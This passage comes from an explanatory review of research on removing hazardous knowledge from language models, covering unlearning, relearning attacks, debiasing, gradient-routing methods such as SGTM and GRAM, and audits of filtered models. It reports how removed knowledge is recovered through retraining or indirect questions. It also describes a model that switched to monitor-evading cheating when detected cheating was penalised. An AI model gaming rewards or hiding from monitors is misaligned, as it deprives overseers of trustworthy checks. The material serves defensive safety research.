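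To test this, they gathered facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. They had Llama 3 8B unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining couldn't teach the model the facts in the test, so any it got right beyond luck must still have been in its weights. As a check, they retrained a model in the same way on invented birthdays it had never learned. It scored at most 31% on the birthdays held back for testing.

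The unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods and all three sets of facts learned in pretraining, provided that unlearning had reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

The 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, recovering 88% of that would mean scoring 53%, and the model would have regained 79% of its original lead over chance. But most of the knowledge was evidently still there. Even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining brought back much of the supposedly removed knowledge.

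The exception was the invented birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning. Two of the three unlearning methods kept recovery below 35%, but the third, RMU, did not. Testing unlearning on facts taught by fine-tuning may therefore make it look more effective than it is.

Some other tests may make unlearning look worse than it is. Feng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some of these tests put substantial new information into the model, so apparent recovery may be new learning. Keeping the training facts separate from the test facts guards against this, but that is hard to do for skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into pieces that reveal nothing about each other. A low recovery rate also doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed, since each fact might be hidden in a different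 way.

### What unlearning leaves in place

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* found that RMU works mainly by flooding the model's internal activity with "junk" when the text is hazardous. Removing the junk restored much of the hazardous knowledge, but not all of it, so RMU also has a deeper effect.

A model can stop using knowledge that it still has. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* suppressed a single French-specific feature in Google's Gemma 3 model. The model stopped producing French but could still understand it. Similarly, the method in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) cut one model's compliance with hazardous requests by 91%, but its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The researchers conclude that the method mostly teaches the model to refuse.

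A model can also recover a removed fact from related facts it still knows. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared direct questions with questions that require combining several facts. For five unlearning methods, the indirect questions recovered more of the supposedly removed knowledge in most of the models tested. The researchers suggest that unlearning blocks direct recall but leaves related facts intact. Those facts then act as proxies, as neighbouring documents can after filtering.

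### Newer methods and the comparison with filtering

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why unlearned knowledge comes back so quickly. A model's internal activity on hazardous text varies mostly along a few directions, and standard unlearning mostly changes the activity along those directions. Under simplifying assumptions, $T$ steps of further training reverse a share

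$$1-e^{-a\sigma^2T}$$

of the change along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$, where $a$ is a constant. Training that reverses 90% of the change along one direction would reverse only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

They therefore focused unlearning on the low-variance directions and combined this with an earlier technique for making unlearning more durable. The table shows their results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with Llama 3.1 8B, for which they used the same kind of split between training and test facts as Deeb and Roger. MLP Breaking disrupts the parts of the model thought to store facts.

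| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with both additions | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with both additions | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

After retraining, the model treated with RMU scored 91% of the way from chance back to its original score, compared with 20% for the best method. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model treated with a different method scored 36% on WMDP's biology questions after retraining, compared with 63% for a standard unlearning method.

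This is progress in making knowledge hard to recover, but it isn't yet evidence that the knowledge is gone. Xiao and colleagues chose directions that retraining reverses slowly, so the knowledge might survive in a form their test can't detect.

Filtering still did better in a direct comparison. Rathi and Radford applied RMU to a model trained on unfiltered text, then measured how much further training on medical text it needed to match the original model. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much further training as the RMU model. A model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as much, and one trained with token removal needed 13 times as much. The advantage of filtering grew with model size. The RMU model needed the least further training even though it started out much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models.

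*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a small amount of loosely related, harmless material could bring back unlearned knowledge, but training on encyclopedia articles had no such effect on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

Relearning speed is an imperfect measure of what a model still knows. Using models released by O'Brien and colleagues, Rosati and colleagues showed that a change that doesn't affect a model's answers can eliminate or reverse the filtered model's apparent advantage. They also constructed an example in which unlearning removes all information about the answers from a model's internal activity, yet one training step restores the ability. Relearning speed therefore doesn't prove whether the knowledge was present before retraining. Deeb and Roger's method has the advantage of testing for particular facts that the retraining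 never supplied.

### Debiased words that still cluster by gender

Researchers trying to remove gender bias from language technology had already faced this problem. Many language systems represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and related words have similar vectors. These vectors pick up stereotypes from text, so "nurse" might be closer to "she" and "engineer" closer to "he". A simple remedy is to find the direction that separates "he" from "she" and remove it from the vectors of words that should be neutral.

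*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested two debiasing methods and found that they were "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it". The measured bias fell, but the supposedly neutral words still clustered by gender. For example, "nurse" might no longer lean towards "she", but it could still be close to "receptionist" and other words that used to lean that way.

One response is to remove more than one direction. *Null It Out* (2020) does this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict gender, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until a new classifier can no longer predict gender.

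An invented example shows why one round may not be enough. Let gender be $z=\pm1$, with both values equally common, and suppose a vector contains two noisy readings of it:

$$x_1=z+e_1,\qquad x_2=z+e_2.$$

The errors are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 4. The best linear classifier gives $x_1$ four times as much weight as $x_2$ and is right 87% of the time. Deleting the direction it uses leaves the combination $x_1-4x_2$. A second classifier can still predict gender correctly from this combination 64% of the time, because deleting the best predictor didn't remove the second reading, which is a weaker proxy for gender.

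Deleting the direction between the two groups' averages would remove gender in one step here, because it leaves only $x_1-x_2=e_1-e_2$, which does not depend on gender. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested a single such projection on real word vectors. The projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the vectors less.

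### A guarantee, and what it leaves out

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact solution for linear predictors. The method makes the smallest possible change that removes all correlation between the vector and the attribute. After that, no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the vector. If the attribute of each person or word is known, the formula is

$$X'=X-\Sigma_{XZ}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}(Z-E[Z]),$$

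where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between the vector $X$ and the attribute $Z$, $\Sigma_{ZZ}$ is the variance of $Z$, and the plus sign means an inverse. This subtracts the part of each number that the attribute predicts. In the insurance example with a correlation of 0.4, the insurer would replace prescriptions $X$ with $X-0.4Z$. Regressing cost on that new variable gives a slope of 1, the same as fitting with age and then fixing it at its average.

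The guarantee covers only linear predictors. For an attribute with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0, while two thirds of group B score −1 and the rest score 2. Both groups average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But anyone who knows the pattern can identify every person's group from their score. Even ranking people by score reveals something about their group, since a random member of A outranks a random member of B two thirds of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't rule out this kind of leak.

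Erasure can leave less behind when a model is trained against a more flexible detector. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a language model so that a second network, the detector, can't find toxicity in its internal activity. On one set of toxic prompts, training against a linear detector lowered a small model's toxicity score from 0.28 to 0.14, and training against a nonlinear one lowered it to 0.10.

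Li and colleagues used linear classifiers to check whether their unlearned models still held hazardous knowledge, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. The answers were therefore no longer easy to read from the models' internal activity, but they could still have been in the weights. Removing one readable signal also leaves in place any proxies that the check doesn't cover.

### Why some bad data may help

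There is still a case for letting a model learn bad material first. Li and colleagues tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic 4chan posts to a constant amount of clean web text. They raised the posts' share of the training text in steps of five percentage points, up to 25%, and trained two models on each mixture.

They then adjusted the models' internal activity during generation to steer them away from toxicity. An automated tool rated the toxicity of the models' responses to 3,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows these scores, with the loss on ordinary web text in brackets. Lower loss indicates better general ability.

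| Steering | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Weak | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Medium | 28.3 (2.72) | 8.2 (2.85) |
| Strong | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

Weak steering made the model trained with 4chan text less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and it reduced general ability much less. Toxicity under steering was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data, and rose again with more. The benefit was less consistent on a second set of prompts. At a loss of about 2.9, the 4chan model had a toxicity score of 14.3 and the clean model 13.3, but with weaker steering the 4chan model had the better trade-off between toxicity and loss.

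This supports the idea that a model controls a tendency better if it represents that tendency clearly. It doesn't show that the model has lost anything, because steering leaves the toxic material in the weights. That may be acceptable for rude language, but it suits hazardous knowledge in an open-weight model poorly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found similar benefits from keeping bad examples in training data, but still considers filtering useful, including for technical topics.

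Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions. They suggest that refusing a removed subject only requires recognising unfamiliar material, whereas recognising toxicity requires telling apart different uses of familiar words.

### Copying the answers into a fresh model

A more promising way to remove knowledge after training is to unlearn it and then train a new model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested what would happen if unlearning produced perfect behaviour. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they then trained both on Korean, the model that had once known Korean learned it much faster.

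A new model with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The result was similar for models that had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers even though one would relearn the removed knowledge faster, and an audit that relies on answers alone could miss this difference.

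Distillation trains one model to copy another's outputs. In practice the developer has no perfectly filtered model to copy, so Lee and colleagues distilled models that had been through ordinary unlearning. The new models relearned the removed skills much more slowly than the unlearned ones, and in some cases about as slowly as models trained only on filtered data. Distillation seems to pass on the teacher's behavior but leave behind much of the knowledge still hidden in its weights. Starting the new model from fresh weights also avoids the shared starting weights that let one model pass a preference for owls to another through lists of numbers.

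Starting afresh is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it. The student starts with the weights

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its size. The student then learns to copy the undamaged unlearned model. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair take longer. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

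Those savings are relative to retraining a model that already exists. A developer who has not trained a model yet would have to train the original first, so filtering is cheaper if good labels are available. The results were also weaker on WMDP. The method made a 2-billion-parameter model more resistant to relearning but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to insufficient training, since distillation used only 0.015% as much text as pretraining.

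Distillation also can't remove knowledge that the teacher's outputs still reveal. If an unlearned model answers indirect questions by combining related facts, a student that matches it closely will probably learn to do so too.

### How close is this to the insurer's remedy?

Unlearning shares the main advantage of the insurer's remedy, since the model doesn't have to rely on related text in place of hazardous text during training. But the insurer's remedy works because age has its own term in the formula, which the insurer can hold constant without changing the others. In an ordinary language model, hazardous knowledge shares weights with everything else, which is why unlearning damages the model's knowledge of virology and leaves indirect ways to reach the hazardous knowledge.

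The labels are also much less complete. An insurer that uses the remedy knows every customer's age, but a developer has labeled only a sample of the hazardous text and has to hope that unlearning extends to the rest. Unlearning has the advantage over filtering that it doesn't need labels for the whole training set, but any gap in the labels can leave knowledge in place.

Finally, the insurer's remedy holds only while the formula stays fixed. Prescriptions still carry information about age, so if someone refits the formula without ages, the slope returns from 1 to 1.8. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can similarly refit it. Li and colleagues presented unlearning mainly as a safeguard for models that companies keep on their own servers, which outsiders have less opportunity to refit.

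A developer could try to steer hazardous knowledge into separate weights during training, as gradient routing does, so that those weights can be removed later. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), a model built with removable parts relearned Harry Potter after their removal at about the same rate as a model that had never read the books, while models that had undergone ordinary unlearning relearned it almost immediately.

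## Can the knowledge be confined to a removable part during training?

Localisation is closer to the insurer's remedy than unlearning is, because it tries to keep hazardous knowledge separate, as the formula does with age. The model still reads the hazardous text, but ideally it stores what it learns in a set of weights, called the module, that the developer will delete.

### Steering what each text changes

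Each training step has two halves. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. In the backward pass, the training program works out how a small change to each weight would affect the error, which is that weight's gradient, and adjusts the weight accordingly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed leaving the forward pass alone and blocking some of the adjustments in the backward pass. In its simplest form, the rule for a piece of text is

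$$\theta_{\text{module}}\leftarrow\theta_{\text{module}}-\eta g_{\text{module}},\qquad \theta_{\text{shared}}\leftarrow\theta_{\text{shared}}-a\,\eta g_{\text{shared}},$$

where $\theta$ stands for weights, $g$ for their gradients and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The developer sets $a=0$ for text labelled hazardous and $a=1$ for everything else.

Their procedure for language models has three steps:

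1. **Expand.** The developer adds new neurons to some of the layers.
2. **Route.** The developer trains the model from scratch on all the text. Every neuron helps with every prediction, but text labelled hazardous changes the new neurons and has little or no effect on the original ones in those layers.
3. **Ablate.** The developer deletes the new neurons and briefly trains the model on ordinary text to repair the damage.

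The first experiment used a model with 28 million parameters and a collection of children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. When all of those stories were labeled, filtering them out removed the knowledge in the way that was hardest to reverse. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering, but the model also got worse at the other stories.

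### Absorption

Missing labels harm routing less than filtering, even though unlabelled hazardous text can change every weight. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption, in which labelled text builds features in the module that are useful for the whole subject. Those features also help the model predict unlabelled text on the subject, which leaves less error for the shared weights to correct.

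A toy calculation makes this concrete. Suppose that predicting hazardous text perfectly takes one unit of knowledge, of which the shared weights hold $s$ and the module holds $m$. The remaining error is $1-s-m$. Labelled text increases only $m$, while unlabelled text increases both equally, always in proportion to the error. If a share $q$ of the hazardous text has labels, then $s$ grows $1-q$ times as fast as $m$. Both stop growing when they add up to one, at which point the shared weights hold

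$$s=\frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

With half the text labelled, that is a third of the knowledge. If a developer used the same labels for filtering, the model would train only on the unlabelled half, and with enough of that text, the shared weights would learn the whole unit. They would also learn the whole unit if the module were switched off whenever the model processed unlabelled text. As expected, Cloud and colleagues saw no absorption in DEMix, an older modular design in which each prediction uses only one module per layer.

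Their other experiments suggest that absorption can extend beyond the labelled words. In one, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal activity, and that number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. In another, they routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", in a model with 700 million parameters. After they deleted the module, repaired the model and retrained it on two of the papers behind WMDP, its loss on such papers was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary web text. Excluding the 20 routed items only reduced the increase on the papers to 0.171.

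Absorption could reduce the pressure to use proxies in the same way. In the ferry example, the developer would keep the printed timetables and route them to a module. Once the module held the timetable, it would predict the departure times in people's diaries, so working them out in the shared weights would do little to improve predictions. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, an online essay, applies this argument to hazardous text that a developer has mislabelled as safe. A filtered model has to store the dangerous facts in its general weights if they help predict that text, whereas a routed model can use the module. The essay adds that the module has to be large enough to hold the facts.

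The module also has to be active when the model reads the diaries. If the developer switches it off because the diaries seem harmless, the shared weights will learn the timetable from them, just as a filtered model would. But if the module stays on, ordinary predictions may come to depend on it, in which case deleting it will do more damage.

### Spanish stories and biology articles

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It reserves a few neurons and one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in every layer. The table shows what happens to each kind of text.

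| Text | Is the module active? | Which weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | Yes | Module only |
| Unlabelled | Yes | Module and shared |
| Labelled harmless | No | Shared only |

In the first experiment, a model with 64 million parameters read children's stories in English and Spanish, and the aim was to remove Spanish. The researchers deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. To measure how much of it reached the shared weights, they trained ordinary models on the English plus varying amounts of Spanish, and looked for the amount that gave the same loss on Spanish as SGTM did after deletion. When 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled, the SGTM model did as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Its leakage was therefore

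$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.7\%.$$

This model's leakage stayed at 2% or less when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. A filter that missed the same text would have 100% leakage by definition. Smaller models leaked more than this one.

The gradients in a trained model also showed direct signs of absorption. Relative to the size of the weights, unlabelled Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the module than in the shared weights. But the shared weights' gradients were only slightly smaller for Spanish than for English, so gradient size can't fully explain the low leakage.

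Spanish is an easy case for studying proxies because English stories reveal little of it. The second experiment is closer to the real problem. It removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. One filter deleted only biology articles, and a stricter one also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match each model on each kind of article, as a share of its full training.

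| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM, module deleted | 1% | 62% | 95% |

SGTM left the least biology knowledge but kept far more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. The filtered models did better on other topics because the computing that would have gone to biology went to those topics instead. The fivefold difference between 5% and 1% is approximate because the 1% figure relies on extending a trend line slightly below the smallest model trained.

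Shilov and colleagues then trained the models on biology again until they matched the unfiltered model. This took 50 steps for a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles internal activity, and 350 for the SGTM model, hence the sevenfold advantage. The model with the strict filter also took 350 steps, and the one with the narrower filter took 325. Because SGTM's general performance was slightly worse, they also compared it with filtered models that had been trained less. SGTM relearned biology faster than the model with the narrower filter at first, then progressed at the same rate. The researchers suggest that some of the biology had been removed only superficially.

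### Four subjects in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends localisation to several subjects at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each subject a small module in every layer. When the model trains on a virology paper, the shared weights and the virology module are active and the other modules are off. Every virology paper updates the virology module, and a chosen fraction of them also update the shared weights. A developer can then switch each module on or off independently, so a model with four modules has 16 possible configurations.

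They measure ability with a compute ratio. If $t(\ell)$ is the number of training steps after which an ordinary model trained on everything reaches a loss of $\ell$ on some subject, then

$$\text{compute ratio}=\frac{t(\ell_{\text{model}})}{t(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})},$$

where both losses are those at the end of training. A ratio of 0.5 means that the model does as well on the subject as the ordinary model did halfway through its training. This is similar to the inverse of Rathi and Radford's slowdown, although they compared models of different sizes.

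The first test used children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. In one comparison, the developer wants to keep stories about aliens and remove stories about deadlines. A filtered model never trained on the deadline stories scored 0.65 on them, meaning that it had learned as much about predicting them from other stories as the ordinary model learned in the first 65% of its training. GRAM with the deadline module deleted scored 0.61.

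These ratios look high because most of a deadline story is ordinary words in an ordinary order, and because loss changes slowly late in training. If ten times as much training lowers loss by 20%, a ratio of 0.65 corresponds to a loss only about 4% above the ordinary model's, and a ratio of 0.61 to about 5% above.

One prompt described a boy at a holiday celebration with ten minutes left before a big event. The ordinary model wrote that time was running out. The filtered model continued with a party and some baking, and GRAM without the module wrote about the boy's favourite firework. Both had learned about celebrations from the other stories, but in these samples they dropped the countdown.

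The second test used models with 800 million parameters and four more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Each made up about 0.25% of the training text. GRAM roughly matched separate filtered models on both kept and removed subjects, using a fifth of the total computing. It also resisted further training on the removed subjects about as well as filtering did. A third test used models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With both methods, the gap on removed subjects between a treated model and an ordinary model of the same size grew as models got larger. But Roland and colleagues note that larger treated models were still better at those subjects than smaller ones.

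GRAM showed its clearest advantage over the filter when the researchers hid half of the labels from models with 400 million parameters. When a model read unlabelled text, GRAM kept every module active and able to learn, while the filter treated the text as harmless. GRAM's ratio was 0.60 on the removed subjects and 0.96 on general text, compared with 0.85 and 0.99 for the filter.

The hidden labels were chosen at random, so the labelled half was a fair sample of the whole. Real classifiers are more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as papers that use unfamiliar terms. Absorption might work less well if none of the labelled text resembles the text the classifier misses, a question Roland and colleagues leave open.

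*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about systematic errors. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that it could cheat on in three ways, only one of which their monitor could detect. When they penalised detected cheating, the model switched to an undetectable method on about 26% of attempts. When they routed detected cheating to a module and then deleted the module, almost no cheating of any kind remained. However, the model had kept to the detectable method during training, so the module had little undetected cheating to absorb. By contrast, hazardous documents that a classifier misses are in the training data whatever the model does.

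### What the shared weights still learn

GRAM trains the shared weights on some of the labelled hazardous text, which improves the model. In the experiments on virology and the other realistic subjects, it trained them on half of the labelled batches. Roland and colleagues varied this fraction in the story experiment. The table gives compute ratios. LoRA, in the last row, trains small add-on weights for each removable topic on top of a base model that was not trained on those topics.

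| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM, shared weights learn from 0% of labelled batches | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, 30% (main setting) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GRAM, 100% | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

As the shared weights learn from more of the labelled text, the model improves at everything, including the topics it is supposed to lose. When they learn from all of it, deleting the module still lowers the score, but retraining restores nearly all of the ability. The shared weights learned this remaining knowledge directly from the labelled text, which is a different problem from proxies.

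The problem is worse if localisation starts late. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied localisation to three already trained models in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. They added new experts, steered hazardous text towards them, and then deleted them. In one model, this lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions only from 79.4% to 64.3%. Bringing it down to 29.6% took a light round of RMU, an unlearning method, so most of the drop came from unlearning.

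Most of the evidence for SGTM and GRAM also comes from measuring how well models predict text. A model could get slightly worse at predicting every virology paper and still answer an important question correctly. Jin and colleagues did test question answering, and another of their models, Qwen3.5, scored 80.8% in biology with the new experts in place and 32.4% without them. They then reattached the experts, fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, and deleted the experts again. The model then scored 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for a model treated with RMU alone. The comparison shows that a developer can continue training a model before releasing it, but provides little evidence about what happens when someone fine-tunes the public version, which has no experts to absorb the hazardous knowledge.

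Some skills may not separate at all. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions in MMLU, but they accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in MMLU score when biology was removed from Jin and colleagues' models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some hazardous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for either GRAM or filtering to separate them cleanly. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

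GRAM also shares filtering's weakness against users who supply the missing information. In an online discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could re-derive missing knowledge. The reply was that the same question applies to filtering, and that both would still help because re-deriving the knowledge takes more computation. A company that hosts its own model could also monitor what users give the model.

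### Less proxy learning than filtering?

The right way to test whether localisation reduces proxy learning is to compare it with a filter that misses nothing. If a filter misses half of the hazardous text, the filtered model can learn directly from that text, so beating it doesn't show that localisation reduces proxy learning. In the insurance example, fixing age at its average predicted costs less accurately than deleting age did, because the predictions no longer used what prescriptions revealed about age. Likewise, if localisation reduces proxy learning, deleting the module should leave a model worse at the removed subject than a perfectly filtered model, without making it worse at unrelated subjects.

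Cloud and colleagues argue that hazardous knowledge can, in principle, be confined to a removable part of a model during training. They point out that a model might learn enough from general biology to help make weapons even if a developer filtered out everything specific to weapons. They suggest that routing could localise that ability so that it can be removed, but they did not test this.

GRAM only matches filtering in its main results. On the stories, its average ratio on removed topics is 0.77, indistinguishable from filtering's 0.78, so the difference between 0.61 and 0.65 in the deadline example means little. When the shared weights learned nothing from labelled text, the ratio fell to 0.69, but the model also got worse at general stories. LoRA also reached 0.69, with a base model that had been trained for less time on the general stories, so a low ratio can reflect a weaker model.

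GRAM also had little chance to relieve the pressure in these experiments. During training on general stories, one randomly chosen module was active half of the time, so any particular module was active for only one batch in eight. In the experiments on scientific papers, each module was active for one batch in 20. The rest of the time, the shared weights had to predict general text without that module, just as a filtered model does.

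SGTM should do better on this point, because Shilov and colleagues left 90% of the non-biology articles unlabelled and the module was active for all of them. The Wikipedia results partly fit this expectation, since less biology knowledge remained than after either filter. The model also did worse on neighbouring subjects than it did after the filter that deleted only biology articles, which makes sense if it had relied on the module for those subjects.

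But medical articles also contain plain biology, which a filter working on whole articles misses. SGTM may have done better by absorbing that text, and the experiment can't distinguish this from reduced proxy learning. The module also learned little biology that could have made proxies unnecessary. Even before deletion, the model was only as good at biology as an unfiltered model trained with 15% of the compute. A looser setting raised this to 70%, but after deletion it was still 12%, higher than with either filter. In the Spanish experiment, SGTM came close to a perfect filter, and the researchers say they don't expect it to do better.

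Routing beat perfect filtering in one experiment, but the experiment tested behaviour rather than knowledge. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on records of coding tasks, half of which showed cheating. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the routed model never did, while a model trained only on the honest records cheated on about 30% of tasks. The original model cheated at about the same rate, so filtering had left an existing tendency unchanged and routing had suppressed it. This was a single training run tested on 99 tasks, and Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. The model had also learned how to cheat before the experiment, so the result doesn't show whether routing would stop a model from working out knowledge it had never been taught.

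## Can an audit still find what a filtered model can do?

Most researchers in these experiments trained the models themselves, so they knew what was in each model's training data. An outside auditor usually gets one finished model and has to find out what it can do. The auditor can ask it questions, give it whole tasks, inspect its internal activity or train it further. Filtering and excision both change what these methods can reveal.

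### Questions and whole tasks

A question test detects facts that a model will state when asked. It works fairly well on a filtered model, because nobody has trained the model to withhold the answers. But a low score on specialist facts is weak evidence that the model lacks the rest of the subject, because filtering may leave principles that ordinary textbooks also teach. After unlearning, a low score can mislead even about the tested facts, since the model may fail a direct question and still reach the same fact through an indirect one.

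Written answers reveal more than multiple-choice ones. Rathi and Radford asked their models how to tell a cold from Covid. A model trained with document filtering replied that a cold typically occurs when the temperature is below 40°F, then correctly listed coughing and sneezing among the symptoms. This answer mixes partial medical knowledge with the everyday meaning of "cold". A model trained with token removal described a cold only as a lack of heat. A multiple-choice test might have marked both models wrong and missed this difference.

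An end-to-end task, like those in Moonshot's unpublished test of software exploits, tests whether a model can combine facts, tools and persistence to get a result. A filtered model may do much better on tasks than on questions, because it can look up facts it lacks. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search the web more effectively than novices, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search engine should still do worse than an unfiltered one. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

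Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on hazardous text, interferes with tasks more than filtering does. O'Brien and colleagues found that, unlike their filtered models, models trained this way did badly even when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. None of the defences worked when the researchers combined such passages with further training. An auditor who tries passages and further training only separately can therefore miss a capability that appears when someone combines them.

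Tasks also take a long time to run, which limits the number of attempts and therefore what an audit with no successes can prove. If a model fails all $n$ independent attempts, the auditor can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about $3/n$. A hundred failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of almost 3%. A model that completes a ten-step task once in 1,024 attempts on average would fail all 100 attempts in 91% of such audits.

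### Looking inside

An auditor can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity, to look for knowledge that doesn't show in the model's answers. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports the best-known result of this kind for a filtered model, the DNA model Evo 2. When the researchers used Evo 2's output to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the average correlation with laboratory measurements was only 0.03. A probe reached 0.16, about the same as the output of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

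That comparison makes the hidden knowledge look larger than it probably was. The researchers trained the probe on thousands of viral measurements, while the protein model's score used none. They also probed Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model with no training on DNA sequences. Evo 2's score was 52.8% higher than Llama's, which was therefore about 0.10. So a probe could reach roughly two thirds of Evo 2's score without using a model of genomes. The other third is better evidence that Evo 2 learned something relevant from the genomes its developers kept. The researchers call the correlations modest and not readily exploitable.

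In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly caution against inferring too much from the presence of information in a network. A probe can succeed because the model knows something, or because the probe has learned the task from its own labels. Running the same probe on a model that can't have the knowledge, as the Evo 2 researchers did, helps distinguish between these explanations.

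A negative probe result is more informative after filtering than after unlearning with RMU, because RMU scrambles the activations that a probe reads, while filtering doesn't train the model to defeat probes. A probe can also combine many weak signals, an advantage over checking proxies one at a time.

### Further training

By training a model further, auditors can detect knowledge that it has but doesn't use. Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary for open-weight models. When they reviewed the field, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

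OpenAI describes that test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). It trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, then had them tested with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. On average over four tests, they did about as well as o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. They scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model, with web browsing. These comparisons help a developer judge how much a release would add to what people can already get, but they don't measure what filtering achieved.

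Further training is probably the best audit of unlearning, but with a filtered model it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from knowledge the model already had and how much from what the training taught it. O'Brien and colleagues add that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on what a model could do, since someone else may find a more effective method.

An auditor can avoid teaching a filtered model the removed subject by training it only on permitted material, as Maiwald and colleagues did with measurements of non-viral proteins. Giving an unfiltered model the same training shows how much of the improvement is general.

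### When the filter and the audit share a definition

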